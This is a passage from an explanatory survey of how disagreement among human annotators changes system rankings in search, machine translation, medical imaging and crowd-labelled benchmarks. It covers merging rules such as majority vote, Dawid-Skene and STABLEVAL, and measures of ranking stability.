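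Eight search researchers were the new annotators, two for each query. They labelled every passage whose official grade was above zero and a sample of the irrelevant ones, about 1,125 passages per person. They did not see the official grades.

On a four-grade relevance scale, agreement between the official assessors and the new annotators was close to chance, with κ between 0.11 and 0.19. It rose to about 0.3 when the grades were merged into relevant and irrelevant. The new annotators agreed with one another only slightly more, with κ between 0.19 and 0.27 on the four-grade scale.

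Annotators disagreed partly because the queries were vague. "Dog day afternoon meaning" could refer to a phrase or to a film. For a query about types of dysarthria (a speech disorder) caused by cerebral palsy, one annotator imagined the worried sibling of a patient. The other imagined someone with medical knowledge who wanted only the specific types, so this annotator rejected nearly every passage. Other disagreements concerned the passages. For "do goldfish grow", a passage that referred to the fish only as "it" could count as an answer or as unintelligible.

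Written narratives did not eliminate the disagreement. Parry and colleagues chose three queries with low, medium and high agreement, and gave annotators one of two fixed narratives for each. The query with the lowest agreement still had the lowest, which they attribute to its ambiguous wording. Three queries are too few to show how much narratives help in general.

Despite the low agreement, the systems mostly kept their order. The average τ with the official ranking was 0.897 when the sampled gold standards could include the official labels and 0.879 when they used only the new annotators' labels. Between 5% and 6% of pairs of systems changed order. The small gap between the two averages suggests that shared labels did not inflate Voorhees's τ by much.

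### Which systems moved

Rankings were stable on average, but a few systems changed position substantially. Parry and colleagues sampled 10,000 gold standards and calculated the probability that any two systems would swap ranks. Systems that swap often usually have nearly equal scores, but some pairs swapped often even though their scores were far apart. These pairs typically consisted of a ranker based on a large language model and another kind of neural ranker.

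Most of the systems concerned are re-rankers, which reorder a list of candidates from a simpler search system to improve it. Older systems that match words hardly changed rank under the new labels. Rankers built on language models, or trained to imitate one (distillation), changed rank the most. GPT-4o fell significantly when it reordered candidates from BM25, a standard word-matching method, but its rank changed less with candidates from ColBERT, a neural system. RankZephyr, distilled from a larger language model, often rose, as did several small neural rankers.

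Parry and colleagues suspect overfitting to the official labels, which can happen even if none of these systems has seen them. Researchers try many designs, publish the ones that score well on the 2019 collection, and use the best systems to train new ones. Over several rounds, this selection could favour rankers whose results match the official assessors' interpretation of the 43 queries. Labels from new annotators who interpret the queries differently would then lower those rankers' scores more than others'.

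Selection is only one possible explanation, because if it alone were responsible, RankZephyr and the small distilled rankers should have fallen as well. For GPT-4o, Parry and colleagues propose that language models are influenced by the order in which they receive the candidates. That could explain why GPT-4o ranked passages poorly, but its ranking was the same under both sets of labels, so it can explain the fall only if the official assessors happened to reward that order more than the eight researchers did. Language models may also prefer a kind of passage that the official assessors liked and the eight researchers did not.

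Testing on new queries judged by the original assessors would help distinguish these explanations. A ranker's advantage should disappear if it came from overfitting to the 43 queries, but remain if it came from matching the assessors' general preferences.

### The human ceiling and the life of a collection

Parry and colleagues also treated the new annotators as if they were search systems. They ranked the passages for each query by the average of the two new grades and scored this ranking against the official labels. Ranking by the average gave an nDCG@10 of 0.81, ranking by the lower grade gave 0.76, and ranking by the higher grade gave 0.79.

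To get a perfect score of 1, a system would have to reproduce one assessor's opinions about ambiguous queries. Parry and colleagues therefore propose 0.81 as a realistic upper bound for this collection and suspect that any system above it has overfitted. They knew of no system that had scored higher, but RankZephyr and rankers based on GPT-4 already scored between 0.78 and 0.80 when given good candidate documents to rank.

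The bound has a margin of error of 0.05 in either direction, which is too wide to separate the best rankers from the annotators or from one another. The annotators also had an easier task than a search system, because they sorted a prepared set of passages that included every one with a positive official grade. But some annotators came from outside the United States and had trouble with queries about American subjects. A system could beat them on such queries by matching the searcher's intent better, without overfitting.

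The bound also applies only to the top of the results. The annotators' order placed 86% of the relevant passages in the first 100, while the best rankers placed 67% to 69% there, even when Parry and colleagues removed unlabelled passages from the rankers' results. The gap is partly due to the annotators already having all the relevant passages, but systems can still improve here without guessing an assessor's preferences.

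Parry and colleagues conclude that a test collection can expire. It may still separate good systems from bad ones, as the high τ shows, when it is no longer useful for choosing among the best. A gain of 0.01 may then reflect a closer match to one assessor's reading of a query rather than a better search engine. NIST already discourages use of the 2021 Deep Learning collection, though for a different reason: its document set had grown so large that the pools missed too many relevant passages.

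## Expert and non-expert judges in translation and medical imaging

A new assessor usually leaves the order of the systems almost unchanged in document retrieval, but a new group of judges reversed much of a published ranking in machine translation. A sentence can have many correct translations, so people score each system's translations directly instead of writing one correct answer in advance.

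The published ranking came from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which has changed its judges and their instructions several times. Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025) recount in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* that the contest's participants first judged the translations, on five-point scales and later by ranking them. WMT then switched to scores from 0 to 100, often given by crowd workers for translations into English. After studies found that professional translators could tell human from machine translations but crowd workers could not, WMT moved towards using professionals.

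### Professional translators judge WMT 2020 again

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues evaluated ten entries from the 2020 contest in each of two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English. Three of the German entries and two of the English ones were human translations, and the rest came from machine systems. Six professional translators per language pair marked the errors in each segment (one or more sentences) with the whole document in view.

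Under this method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a segment gets 5 points for each major error, 1 for each minor error and 0.1 for each minor punctuation error, or 25 points if it is too garbled to analyse. Three translators marked each segment. An entry's score is its average over all segments, and lower is better.

Freitag and colleagues also collected ratings on a seven-point scale from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), once from crowd workers and once from six other professionals. The table shows how the English-German entries ranked under each method.

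| Entry | Official WMT | Crowd workers, scale | Professionals, scale | Professionals, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human-A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human-P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tohoku | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

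Of the 45 pairs in these published ranks, 16 change order between the official ranking and the error-based one, which works out to a Kendall's τ of 0.29. Human-P, a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as heavily as they could, rises from tenth to third and accounts for seven of the 16 swaps. Without Human-P, τ is 0.50.

In Chinese-English, nine entries have an official score. Half of their 36 pairs change order between the two rankings, so Kendall's τ is 0.00. One of the nine is a human translation, which moves from last place to first and accounts for eight of the 18 swaps. For the eight machine systems alone, τ is 0.29.

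Some of these swaps are probably due to chance. WMT standardised each judge's scores to a standard deviation of 1 and collected about 670 ratings per English-German entry. If the ratings were independent, the difference between two entries would have a standard error of about √(2/670) = 0.055. Human-P scored 0.299, within 0.03 of the three entries just above it, so it could easily have come seventh. But chance is unlikely to explain the swap between Human-P and OPPO. OPPO scored 0.495, more than three standard errors higher than Human-P, yet the professionals gave OPPO 2.25 error points and Human-P 1.41.

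### Separating the judges from their instructions

The official and error-based evaluations had different judges, instructions and numbers of ratings, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered. The ratings on the seven-point scale help separate the effect of the judges, because crowd workers and professionals both used that scale. All values of τ below come from counting pairs in the published tables.

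| Rankings compared | Main differences | English-German | Chinese-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official and professionals' errors | judges, instructions, number of ratings | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Crowd workers' scale and professionals' scale | judges, number of ratings | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Professionals' scale and professionals' errors | instructions, individual translators | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Crowd workers' scale and official | judges, instructions, number of ratings | 0.38 | −0.28 |

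The two groups of professionals ranked the entries almost identically, although they were different people with different instructions. Changing the instructions therefore made little difference to the ranking when professionals did the judging. The groups agreed much less on single segments, where τ was about 0.5.

Changing the judges made little difference in English-German either. Crowd workers and professionals ordered all but three of the 45 system pairs the same way. Similarly, experts and crowd workers ranked six chatbots in the same order on MultiPref. The official German judges were researchers and translators, yet the crowd workers' ranking was far closer to the professionals' error-based ranking (τ = 0.82) than the official ranking was. A lack of expertise is therefore a poor explanation for the official result.

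The design of the official evaluation is a more likely explanation. It had fewer than half as many ratings as segments, and judges rated different documents for different systems, so a system could score higher because its documents were easier. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a ranking would need about 950 professional ratings per system for English-German and 3,700 for Chinese-English to reach an expected τ of 0.9 with their full results. The official evaluation had about 670 and 1,720 ratings per system, and the judgments were less careful.

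The official Chinese-English ranking was fragile even with the same judges. Ranking the nine entries by the judges' raw scores instead of the standardised ones reverses the order of 13 of the 36 pairs, giving a τ of 0.28 between the two rankings.

The crowd workers' scores for eight of the ten Chinese-English entries were within 0.12 points of one another. These small gaps cannot fully explain the swaps, because the professionals' scale scores for the eight machine systems spanned only 0.14 points and still gave the same order as the error counts, apart from one tie.

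One reason may be that each professional judged all ten translations of a document. Among those who marked errors in Chinese-English translations, the strictest gave an average of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient 3.50. Such differences mostly cancel out when the same person judges every system on the same text.

The professionals also supplied three ratings per segment, while the crowd workers supplied only one. Part of the gap between the groups could therefore be noise from having fewer crowd ratings. Ranking the entries again with one randomly chosen professional rating per segment would show how large that part is.

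In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) changed the task but kept the same judges. For each translation, three professionals marked errors in it alone, marked errors with a second translation beside it, and chose the better of the two without marking errors. Song and colleagues report stable system rankings under all three methods, although they deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

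The professionals marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. When two Chinese-English systems made the same mistake, judges using this setup marked it in both translations 67.5% of the time, compared with only 27% for judges who saw one translation at a time. A shared mistake that a judge marks in only one translation counts against only one system. Over many segments, these oversights should largely cancel out, which would explain why the rankings stayed stable.

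### Why some judges put human translations last

Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check, and so undervalue a free translation like Human-P. Their results support this only weakly, because the crowd workers ranked Human-P fifth and the professionals ranked it third, while the researchers and translators who did the official judging ranked it last.

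For Chinese-English, the official crowd workers did not see the Chinese text. They compared each entry with a human reference translation, so a correct translation that differed from the reference could look wrong. The crowd workers who used the seven-point scale saw the source and placed the same human translation above three machine systems, but they still ranked it far lower than the professionals did.

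Haq and colleagues found the same pattern in newer data. They paid crowd workers to compare ten German-English entries from WMT 2022 with a reference translation. The human translation among the entries came last, both when the workers read the entries and when they listened to them through a speech program. The researchers had screened the workers for reliability, and only about a fifth passed. The study can't separate the crowd workers' taste from the effect of judging against a reference, because every judge was a crowd worker and every judge used a reference.

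When a human translation ranks last, machines appear to have surpassed human translators. But in both language pairs from 2020, the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine system.

### Consequences for automatic metrics

Developers can't hire translators every time they change a system, so they score its translations with programs called automatic metrics. Researchers choose among metrics by checking how well each one reproduces a human ranking of systems, so a different human ranking can change which metric looks best.

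Freitag and colleagues tested this with the metrics submitted to WMT 2020. The table gives the average τ between the metrics' rankings of the systems and each human ranking. The baseline metrics, such as BLEU, mostly count words or strings of characters that match a reference.

| Metrics and entries | English-German, official | English-German, professionals | Chinese-English, official | Chinese-English, professionals |
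|---|---|---|---|---|
| All metrics, machine systems only | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Baseline metrics, machine systems only | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| All metrics, human translations included | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The baseline metrics did better than the average metric when judged against the official Chinese-English ranking, but worse when judged against the professionals' ranking. A developer would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether simple matching is good enough, depending on the ranking used. The evidence is weak, because with eight machine systems the fall from 0.51 to 0.34 amounts to between two and three pairs per metric.

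The drop in the bottom row is much larger. The metrics' rankings of machine systems matched the professionals' fairly well, but their scores did not reflect how much better the human translations were. The official ranking partly hid this weakness because its judges had also placed some human translations low. Almost every metric also matched the professionals' ranking of the machine systems better than the official human scores did. An ordinary comparison with the official scores would have counted some of these metrics' correct decisions as errors.

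Metrics can also mislead once developers design systems around them. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ranked systems by automatic scores in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, published before the human results of the 2025 contest were ready. They warned that the ranking might favour systems that produce several candidate translations and use a metric to pick one.

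The final results confirmed that the automatic scores were biased. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first by automatic scores in all language pairs except one, but human judges rated it considerably lower than the best systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, winning in 14 language pairs.

The bias can also affect which systems people judge. In 2025, WMT used automatic scores to select about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation, and the others kept their automatic rank as the official result. Human judges might therefore never have seen a good system that the metrics undervalued.

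The best metric also depends on whether researchers compare systems or individual translated segments. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models ranked systems well, while older metrics that use a reference did better on individual segments.

### WMT evaluations from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, WMT adopted Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which judges mark minor and major errors and then score the segment from 0 to 100. Popov, Negodin and colleagues repeated the 2024 English-Russian evaluation on 497 segments from eight entries in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026). Their first group of judges, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English but not necessarily trained translators, followed the same method as the official judges.

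The new judges spent a median of about two and a half minutes on each segment, compared with 34 seconds in the official evaluation. They marked 3.34 errors per segment, compared with 0.65, and the official judges had found only a quarter of the errors that the new judges marked.

| Entry | Official score | New judges' score | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 90.5 | 76.0 | −14.5 |
| Unbabel-Tower70B | 89.4 | 70.6 | −18.9 |
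| Human reference | 89.1 | 73.0 | −16.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 88.5 | 75.5 | −13.0 |
| Yandex | 86.8 | 70.6 | −16.2 |
| GPT-4 | 85.7 | 70.0 | −15.7 |
| ONLINE-G | 85.6 | 68.0 | −17.6 |
| Llama3-70B | 78.2 | 63.2 | −15.0 |

The new judges found five times as many errors but reversed the order of only four of the 28 pairs, for a τ of 0.71. Scores fell by an average of 16 points, but the standard deviation of the shifts was only 1.8 points, so most of the fall was common to all eight entries. Unbabel's system lost 4.4 points more than Dubformer's and fell from second place to fifth. All four reversals were among the top five entries. The official scores showed no significant difference between any of these, so the reversals may be due to noise in the official ranking.

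Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system was one of the eight, and the new judges were in-house evaluators. Yandex's system rose only one place in the new judges' ranking.

Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter more than the method. Results from their second group, 13 professional translators who scored accuracy and fluency separately, show that the same experts can also rank systems differently depending on the criterion. The reference translation ranked third for accuracy and first for fluency, while Claude 3.5 ranked second for accuracy and fifth for fluency. Counting pairs gives a τ of 0.43 between the two rankings, lower than the 0.71 between the two groups that used ESA.

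WMT's human judges in 2025 ranged from professional translators to students and a paid crowd of bilingual speakers, depending on the language pair. Better-qualified judges did not always agree more with one another. When judges scored the same translations, the correlation between them was 0.23 for English-Chinese, where they were professional translators or linguists, and 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, where they were three members of the paid crowd. The systems and translations differed between languages, so these figures don't show that the crowd judged better. Judges can also agree with one another without telling the systems apart, as the crowd ratings on SummEval showed.

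Kocmi and colleagues list only one annotator each for English-Czech and Czech-German, so one person's preferences could favour the same system throughout.

Human translations were among the winners in only six of 15 language pairs in 2025. Most of the judges were professionals or other bilingual speakers, so this is stronger evidence of good machine translation than the official 2020 results. But judges who look for errors may miss some of what makes a human translation better, such as an author's voice, especially in fiction.

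For 2026, WMT moved to contrastive ESA, which shows judges several translations of the same document at once. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues tested the method in *Contrastive ESA* (2026) with professional translators on ten English-Japanese entries. Showing three translations together instead of one at a time cut the average time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and the average difference between two judges' scores for the same translation from 20 to 17 points.

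The human translation rose from fifth place to third when judges saw three translations at once. Across all ten entries, four of the 45 pairs changed order, giving a τ of 0.82. The ranking changed about as much when Zouhar and colleagues kept the method the same and used only part of the data (average τ of about 0.8). The human translation's rise may therefore be due to chance, though it held when judges saw four translations at once.

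WMT's choice of method again affects the ranking of metrics, since WMT (2026) ranks them by their correlation with the contrastive scores. *In the Blind* (2026), which describes a set of reference translations that WMT entered as a competing system, reports that the human evaluation behind those scores covered 48 systems and 102,060 annotation items. Only about 19% of the combinations of system and segment have more than one annotation, so most have no second judgment to compare with the first.

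### Outlines drawn by different observers

Medical imaging competitions often ask systems to outline a structure, such as a tumour or an organ, in a scan. The gold standard is an outline that a person, usually called an observer, drew by hand. A common metric is the Dice coefficient, which is F1 applied to pixels:

Dice = 2 × (pixels inside both outlines) / (pixels inside one + pixels inside the other)

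Suppose two observers outline a tumour with a blurred edge. Observer 1 leaves the edge out and outlines an area of 900 pixels, while observer 2 includes it and outlines 1,200 pixels, including all of observer 1's 900.

| System | Pixels outlined | Dice, observer 1 | Dice, observer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| B | 1,150 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

System A scores higher against observer 1's outline of the tumour, while System B scores higher against observer 2's. Adding more scans would not resolve this if each observer treats blurred edges the same way every time. Even experienced doctors can disagree like this, because the scan may not show where the tumour ends.

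Disagreement between observers also lowers the Dice coefficient more for small structures. If two observers' outlines of a round lesion differ by one pixel all the way around, the Dice coefficient between them is 0.98 when the smaller outline has a radius of 50 pixels, but only 0.82 when it has a radius of 5. The results of a competition on small lesions are therefore more sensitive to the choice of observer.

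Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) examined 150 competitions in *Why Rankings of Biomedical Image Analysis Competitions Should Be Interpreted with Care*. They found that a system's rank was generally not robust to a change of observer. It also depended on the test images and on whether, for example, the organisers averaged the scores before ranking the systems or ranked the systems on each image and then averaged the ranks. If the winner changes when the observer changes, the cause could be a real difference in how observers annotate the images, or only a lead so narrow that a different set of images would also have reversed it.

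*Labelling Instructions Matter in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2023) separated the effect of the annotators from that of their instructions more directly than earlier work. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues had 156 professional annotators and 708 crowd workers label 14,040 images, with instructions of varying detail. The professionals did consistently better. Adding example pictures to the instructions improved the labels substantially, but adding more text alone did not. The experiment measured label quality but did not rank systems, so it does not show whether the crowd workers' mistakes would have favoured any system.

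## Combining several annotators and reporting the result

Most translations in WMT's latest evaluation have only one annotation, but many benchmarks collect several labels for each item, and their organisers need a rule for merging them. Different rules produce different gold standards, so changing the rule can reverse the order of two systems in the ranking, just as changing the annotators can.

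### Five merging rules applied to ten comments

In this invented example, three annotators read ten online comments and flag the toxic ones. Two systems do the same.

| | Comments flagged |
|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Annotator 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 |
| Annotator 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 |
| System A | 1, 2, 4 |
| System B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 |

Under majority vote, a comment is toxic if at least two annotators flagged it. One flag is enough under the union, while the intersection requires all three. Averaging keeps every label, and a system's score on each comment is the share of annotators who agree with it. In adjudication, another person decides the label of each comment on which the annotators disagreed. Suppose the adjudicator sides with the majority on all of these except comment 6, which contains an insult that only annotator 3 had recognised.

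| Rule | Toxic comments | System A, out of 10 | System B, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1–5 | 8 | 7 |
| Union | 1–8 | 5 | 8 |
| Intersection | 1–3 | 8 | 7 |
| Averaging | no single list | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Adjudication | 1–6 | 7 | 8 |

The two systems differ on only three comments. System A misses comment 3, which all the annotators flagged, and System B flags comments 6 and 7, which only annotator 3 flagged. Under majority vote, A makes one error on these comments and B makes two, so A ranks higher. Under averaging, A still falls a full point behind B on comment 3, but B falls only a third of a point behind A on each of comments 6 and 7, so B ranks higher. Under adjudication, the order depends on one person's decision about one comment.

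These labels were chosen to make the order of the systems change. On the keyphrase collections, using the union or the intersection of the annotators' labels changed the order of only a few pairs of systems, but on MultiPref the rule for breaking ties had more influence.

Adjudication can change results substantially. In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) had three people read 651 descriptions of grants to US universities and decide whether each grant was for research. They disagreed on 152 descriptions and settled those together. The estimated total for research was $13.49 billion with the adjudicated labels, $2.20 billion more than with the first reader's labels alone. Koomullil also compared two ways of choosing which descriptions a person should check. The same method had the lower error under each set of labels, by 42% with the adjudicated labels but by only 9% to 36% with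 a single reader's labels or the readers' majority.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Majority vote gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's reliability from the annotators' labels alone. It assumes that every item has one true class and that, given that class, annotators err independently.

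The method describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, which gives the probability that the annotator assigns each label to an item of each true class. For toxic comments, the matrix reduces to two rates: how often the annotator flags a toxic comment and how often they flag a harmless one.

1. Take the majority labels as a first guess. In the example, comments 1 to 5 start as toxic and 6 to 10 as harmless.
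2. Estimate every annotator's rates, and the share of comments that are toxic, as if the current guess were true.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each comment is toxic.
4. Return to step 2, counting a comment with a probability of 0.67 as 0.67 of a toxic comment and 0.33 of a harmless one. Stop when the estimates settle.

The first pass through step 2 gives these rates:

| | Flags a toxic comment | Flags a harmless comment |
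|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Annotator 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Annotator 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

For step 3, write μ_c for the share of items in class c and π_r(c, y) for the probability that annotator r gives label y to an item of class c. The probability that an item belongs to class c is proportional to

μ_c × π_1(c, y_1) × π_2(c, y_2) × π_3(c, y_3)

Annotators 2 and 3 flagged comment 5 and annotator 1 did not. This gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.08 for toxic and 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04 for harmless, so the probability that the comment is toxic is 0.08/0.12 = 0.67. Comment 8, which only annotator 2 flagged, gets 0.25. Comments 6 and 7 get zero because annotator 2, who never misses a toxic comment by the current estimates, did not flag them.

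With further passes, the algorithm overturns the majority. The probability for comment 5 drops below one half on the fifth pass, and the estimates move towards a solution in which annotator 1 is always right. Ten comments are far too few to show which annotators are reliable, and the algorithm has turned small differences in the first guess into near certainty. This is much less likely with thousands of labels per annotator, provided the assumptions hold.

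### STABLEVAL

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model of annotators but scores systems differently. The usual Dawid-Skene method ends by giving each item its most probable class, whereas STABLEVAL uses the probabilities to calculate an expected score for each answer. If an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, a 30% chance of being partly correct and a 50% chance of being correct, and these levels are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, the answer earns 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. A system's score is the average over its answers. STABLEVAL also starts from mild prior assumptions about the annotators, which stop their estimated rates from reaching exactly 0 or 1 when there is little data.

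To define ranking stability, Bonagiri and colleagues rank the systems with all the annotators, rank them again with a random subset of fixed size, and compute Kendall's τ-b between the two rankings. Stability is the average τ-b over subsets, so a value of 1 means that every subset gives the same order as the full set of annotators.

The STABLEVAL paper argues that the ranking under majority vote cannot be perfectly stable (a score of 1) if a single vote decides any item. That does not follow, because changing one label shifts a system's score only slightly, which reorders two systems only if their scores are close. In favor of STABLEVAL, the paper argues that the method's ranking converges as the number of items grows, whichever annotators remain. This holds only if the method's model is correct, including its assumption that each item has one true answer.

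They tested the method on four sets of human judgements. The last two columns of the table show the average standard deviation of a system's rank when they resampled the annotators.

| Dataset | Systems | Annotators | Systems whose rank differs from majority vote | Variation, majority vote | Variation, STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, chatbot answers | 6 | 65 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| ConvAbuse, abuse in conversations | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
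| QAGS, factual accuracy of summaries | 2 | 169 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR, medical summaries | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

On MT-Bench, STABLEVAL raised one chatbot's score from 0.48 to 0.62 but left all six ranks unchanged, and it improved stability modestly. On MSLR, it changed which system ranked first and was less stable than majority vote. MSLR has only 39 summaries and two annotators, too few to estimate either annotator's reliability.

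How Bonagiri and colleagues prepared the labels mattered at least as much on MT-Bench. Its annotators had compared pairs of answers, so the researchers converted wins to correct, ties to partly correct and losses to incorrect. Counting ties as wins, rather than as partly correct, put GPT-3.5 ahead of GPT-4.

In simulations with known true scores, STABLEVAL ranked systems slightly more accurately than majority vote when 40% of annotators gave adversarial labels (99.8% compared with 98.8%). Bonagiri and colleagues say its scores were also consistently closer to the true scores than majority vote's, but their results include exceptions, such as the setting with three labels per item. Stability is a limited goal, since a method that ignored the labels and ranked systems alphabetically would be perfectly stable.

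### Scoring against the whole distribution of labels

Organisers can also leave the labels unmerged and ask each system to predict the share of annotators who chose each label. Two of the three annotators flagged comment 5, so the target there is 0.67 toxic and 0.33 harmless. A system that predicts 0.5 for each is off by about 0.17 on both. The sum of these errors is its Manhattan distance, 0.33, where lower is better.

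Such a score can reverse a majority-vote ranking. Suppose 60% of annotators flag a comment, and one system gives it a 90% chance of being flagged while a second gives it 45%. Only the first system is right by majority vote, but the second is closer to the annotators' split, with a Manhattan distance of 0.3 rather than 0.6. For systems that output only yes or no, Manhattan distance gives the same ranking as averaging, so it would rank System B above System A.

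*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes Learning with Disagreements, a contest built on this idea. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets, covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. One task was to predict the distribution of labels, and the other was to predict each annotator's label. For labels on a scale, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which treats a prediction of 5 as a smaller error than a prediction of 1 when the correct label is 6.

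Opt-ICL, a language model that received examples of each annotator's earlier labels, won both tasks overall, and the next three teams also finished in the same order in both. The two rankings agreed less on single datasets. Seven teams have separate results for both tasks on the irony data, and τ between their two rankings, calculated from the published scores, is 0.52. BoN Appetite came fourth of the seven teams at predicting the distribution of labels and last at predicting individual annotators' labels, where it made more errors than a program that always gave the most frequent label.

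We cannot tell from the contest whether distribution-based scores rank real entrants differently from majority-vote scores. The 2023 edition used both F1 and a distribution-based score, but the 2025 edition dropped F1. The arithmetic above shows that the order can change, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

A distribution of labels also describes only the people who gave them. The same four annotators labelled all the items in the paraphrase and inference datasets, and every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. A high score on that test data shows that a system has learned these annotators' habits, which may differ from other annotators' habits.

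### Minority judgements

Suppose that comments 6 and 7 both insult a group to which only annotator 3 belongs. Majority vote labels them harmless, and adding more such comments would not change that. Dawid-Skene estimates each annotator's reliability from their agreement with the others, so it rates annotator 3 as less reliable and gives their flags less weight on other comments too. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that models like theirs can hide genuine minority views. Basile and colleagues object more generally to evaluating against a single truth.

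The usual objection to ranking systems separately for each annotator is that a benchmark needs a single ranking. A company that has to install one moderation system learns little from many rankings. Scoring systems against the distribution of annotators' labels produces a single ranking, but it can still give minority judgements little weight. If only 5 of 100 annotators recognise an insult, the target becomes 5% toxic, and a system that ignores the insult loses very little of its score.

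The need for a single ranking justifies choosing a main one, but that ranking doesn't have to be based on majority vote. If the moderation system is meant to protect the insulted group, that group's labels may be the better gold standard for those comments. The individual labels are still worth keeping, since other users may need a different ranking.

### Checking the order against annotators and halves

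The simplest check is to score the same system outputs against each annotator's labels separately, which requires no new labels. In the toxic-comment example, System A leads by one comment under annotators 1 and 2, but System B leads by three under annotator 3, a reversal that the majority-vote score of 8 to 7 doesn't show.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, compared rankings from professional translators who had marked errors in the same documents. For 15 English-German entries, the average τ between two translators' rankings was 0.69, which means that about 16 of the 105 pairs of entries changed order. For 13 English-Chinese entries, the average was 0.85, although the translators agreed less on single documents (0.29, against 0.40 for English-German).

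When each person labels only a few items, individual rankings are too noisy to compare. Researchers can instead split the annotators at random into two halves, rank the systems with each half, and repeat. Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) used this check in *PhyGround*, which tests whether generated videos obey physical laws. After removing inattentive participants, they had 352 annotators, who had rated videos from eight models on a scale from 1 to 5. Over 100 random splits, Kendall's τ-b between halves averaged 0.83 and Spearman's ρ averaged 0.93, so two or three of the 28 pairs of models typically changed order.

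That is good agreement, given that each half had only about one rating per video. But all the annotators came from selective North American universities, so these figures are only a baseline for comparisons with other groups.

Lin and colleagues also published a 95% bootstrap interval for each model's score, calculated by resampling the annotators' ratings within each video. These intervals give a rough range of ranks for each model. Its best rank is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own, and its worst rank is the total number of models minus the number whose intervals lie wholly below its own.

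| Model | Score | 95% interval | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-27B-A14B | 3.282 | 3.234–3.343 | 1–2 |
| Veo-3.1 | 3.280 | 3.228–3.339 | 1–2 |
| OmniWeaving | 3.101 | 3.060–3.156 | 3 |
| Cosmos-14B | 2.904 | 2.852–2.947 | 4 |
| LTX-2.3-22B | 2.698 | 2.644–2.743 | 5–6 |
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B | 2.628 | 2.585–2.682 | 5–8 |
| Cosmos-2B | 2.585 | 2.546–2.629 | 6–8 |
| LTX-2-19B | 2.564 | 2.520–2.611 | 6–8 |

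Lin and colleagues describe neighbouring intervals as mostly non-overlapping, but four of the seven neighbouring pairs overlap. The ranges are conservative, because two systems can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little. They still show that third and fourth place are secure and first place is not. Replacing the mean rating of each video with the median did not change the ranking, but giving all 13 physical laws equal weight swapped the top two models.

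### Stable ranking probability

Riley and colleagues examined which evaluation designs would give the same ranking if repeated. Their measure, stable ranking probability, compares pairs of studies with the same design. A pair counts as stable if every significant difference in one study has the same direction in the other, whether or not it is significant there. For example, if one study finds system A significantly better than B and C significantly better than D, the other must also place A above B and C above D.

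They chose this strict measure because τ mostly reflects systems that are easy to separate. But a study too small to find any significant difference passes the new measure automatically, so papers should report the number of significant differences alongside the probability.

Riley and colleagues simulated thousands of smaller studies by sampling from nearly 140,000 ratings. Having the same translator rate every system's translation of a document roughly doubled the stability of the rankings for English-German, compared with assigning translations freely. Rescaling each translator's scores to the same mean and spread helped most when the study design had given some systems stricter raters than others.

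One study compared one rating per translation with two ratings per translation on half as many documents. Using one rating on more documents consistently gave more stable results.

### More items or more annotators per item

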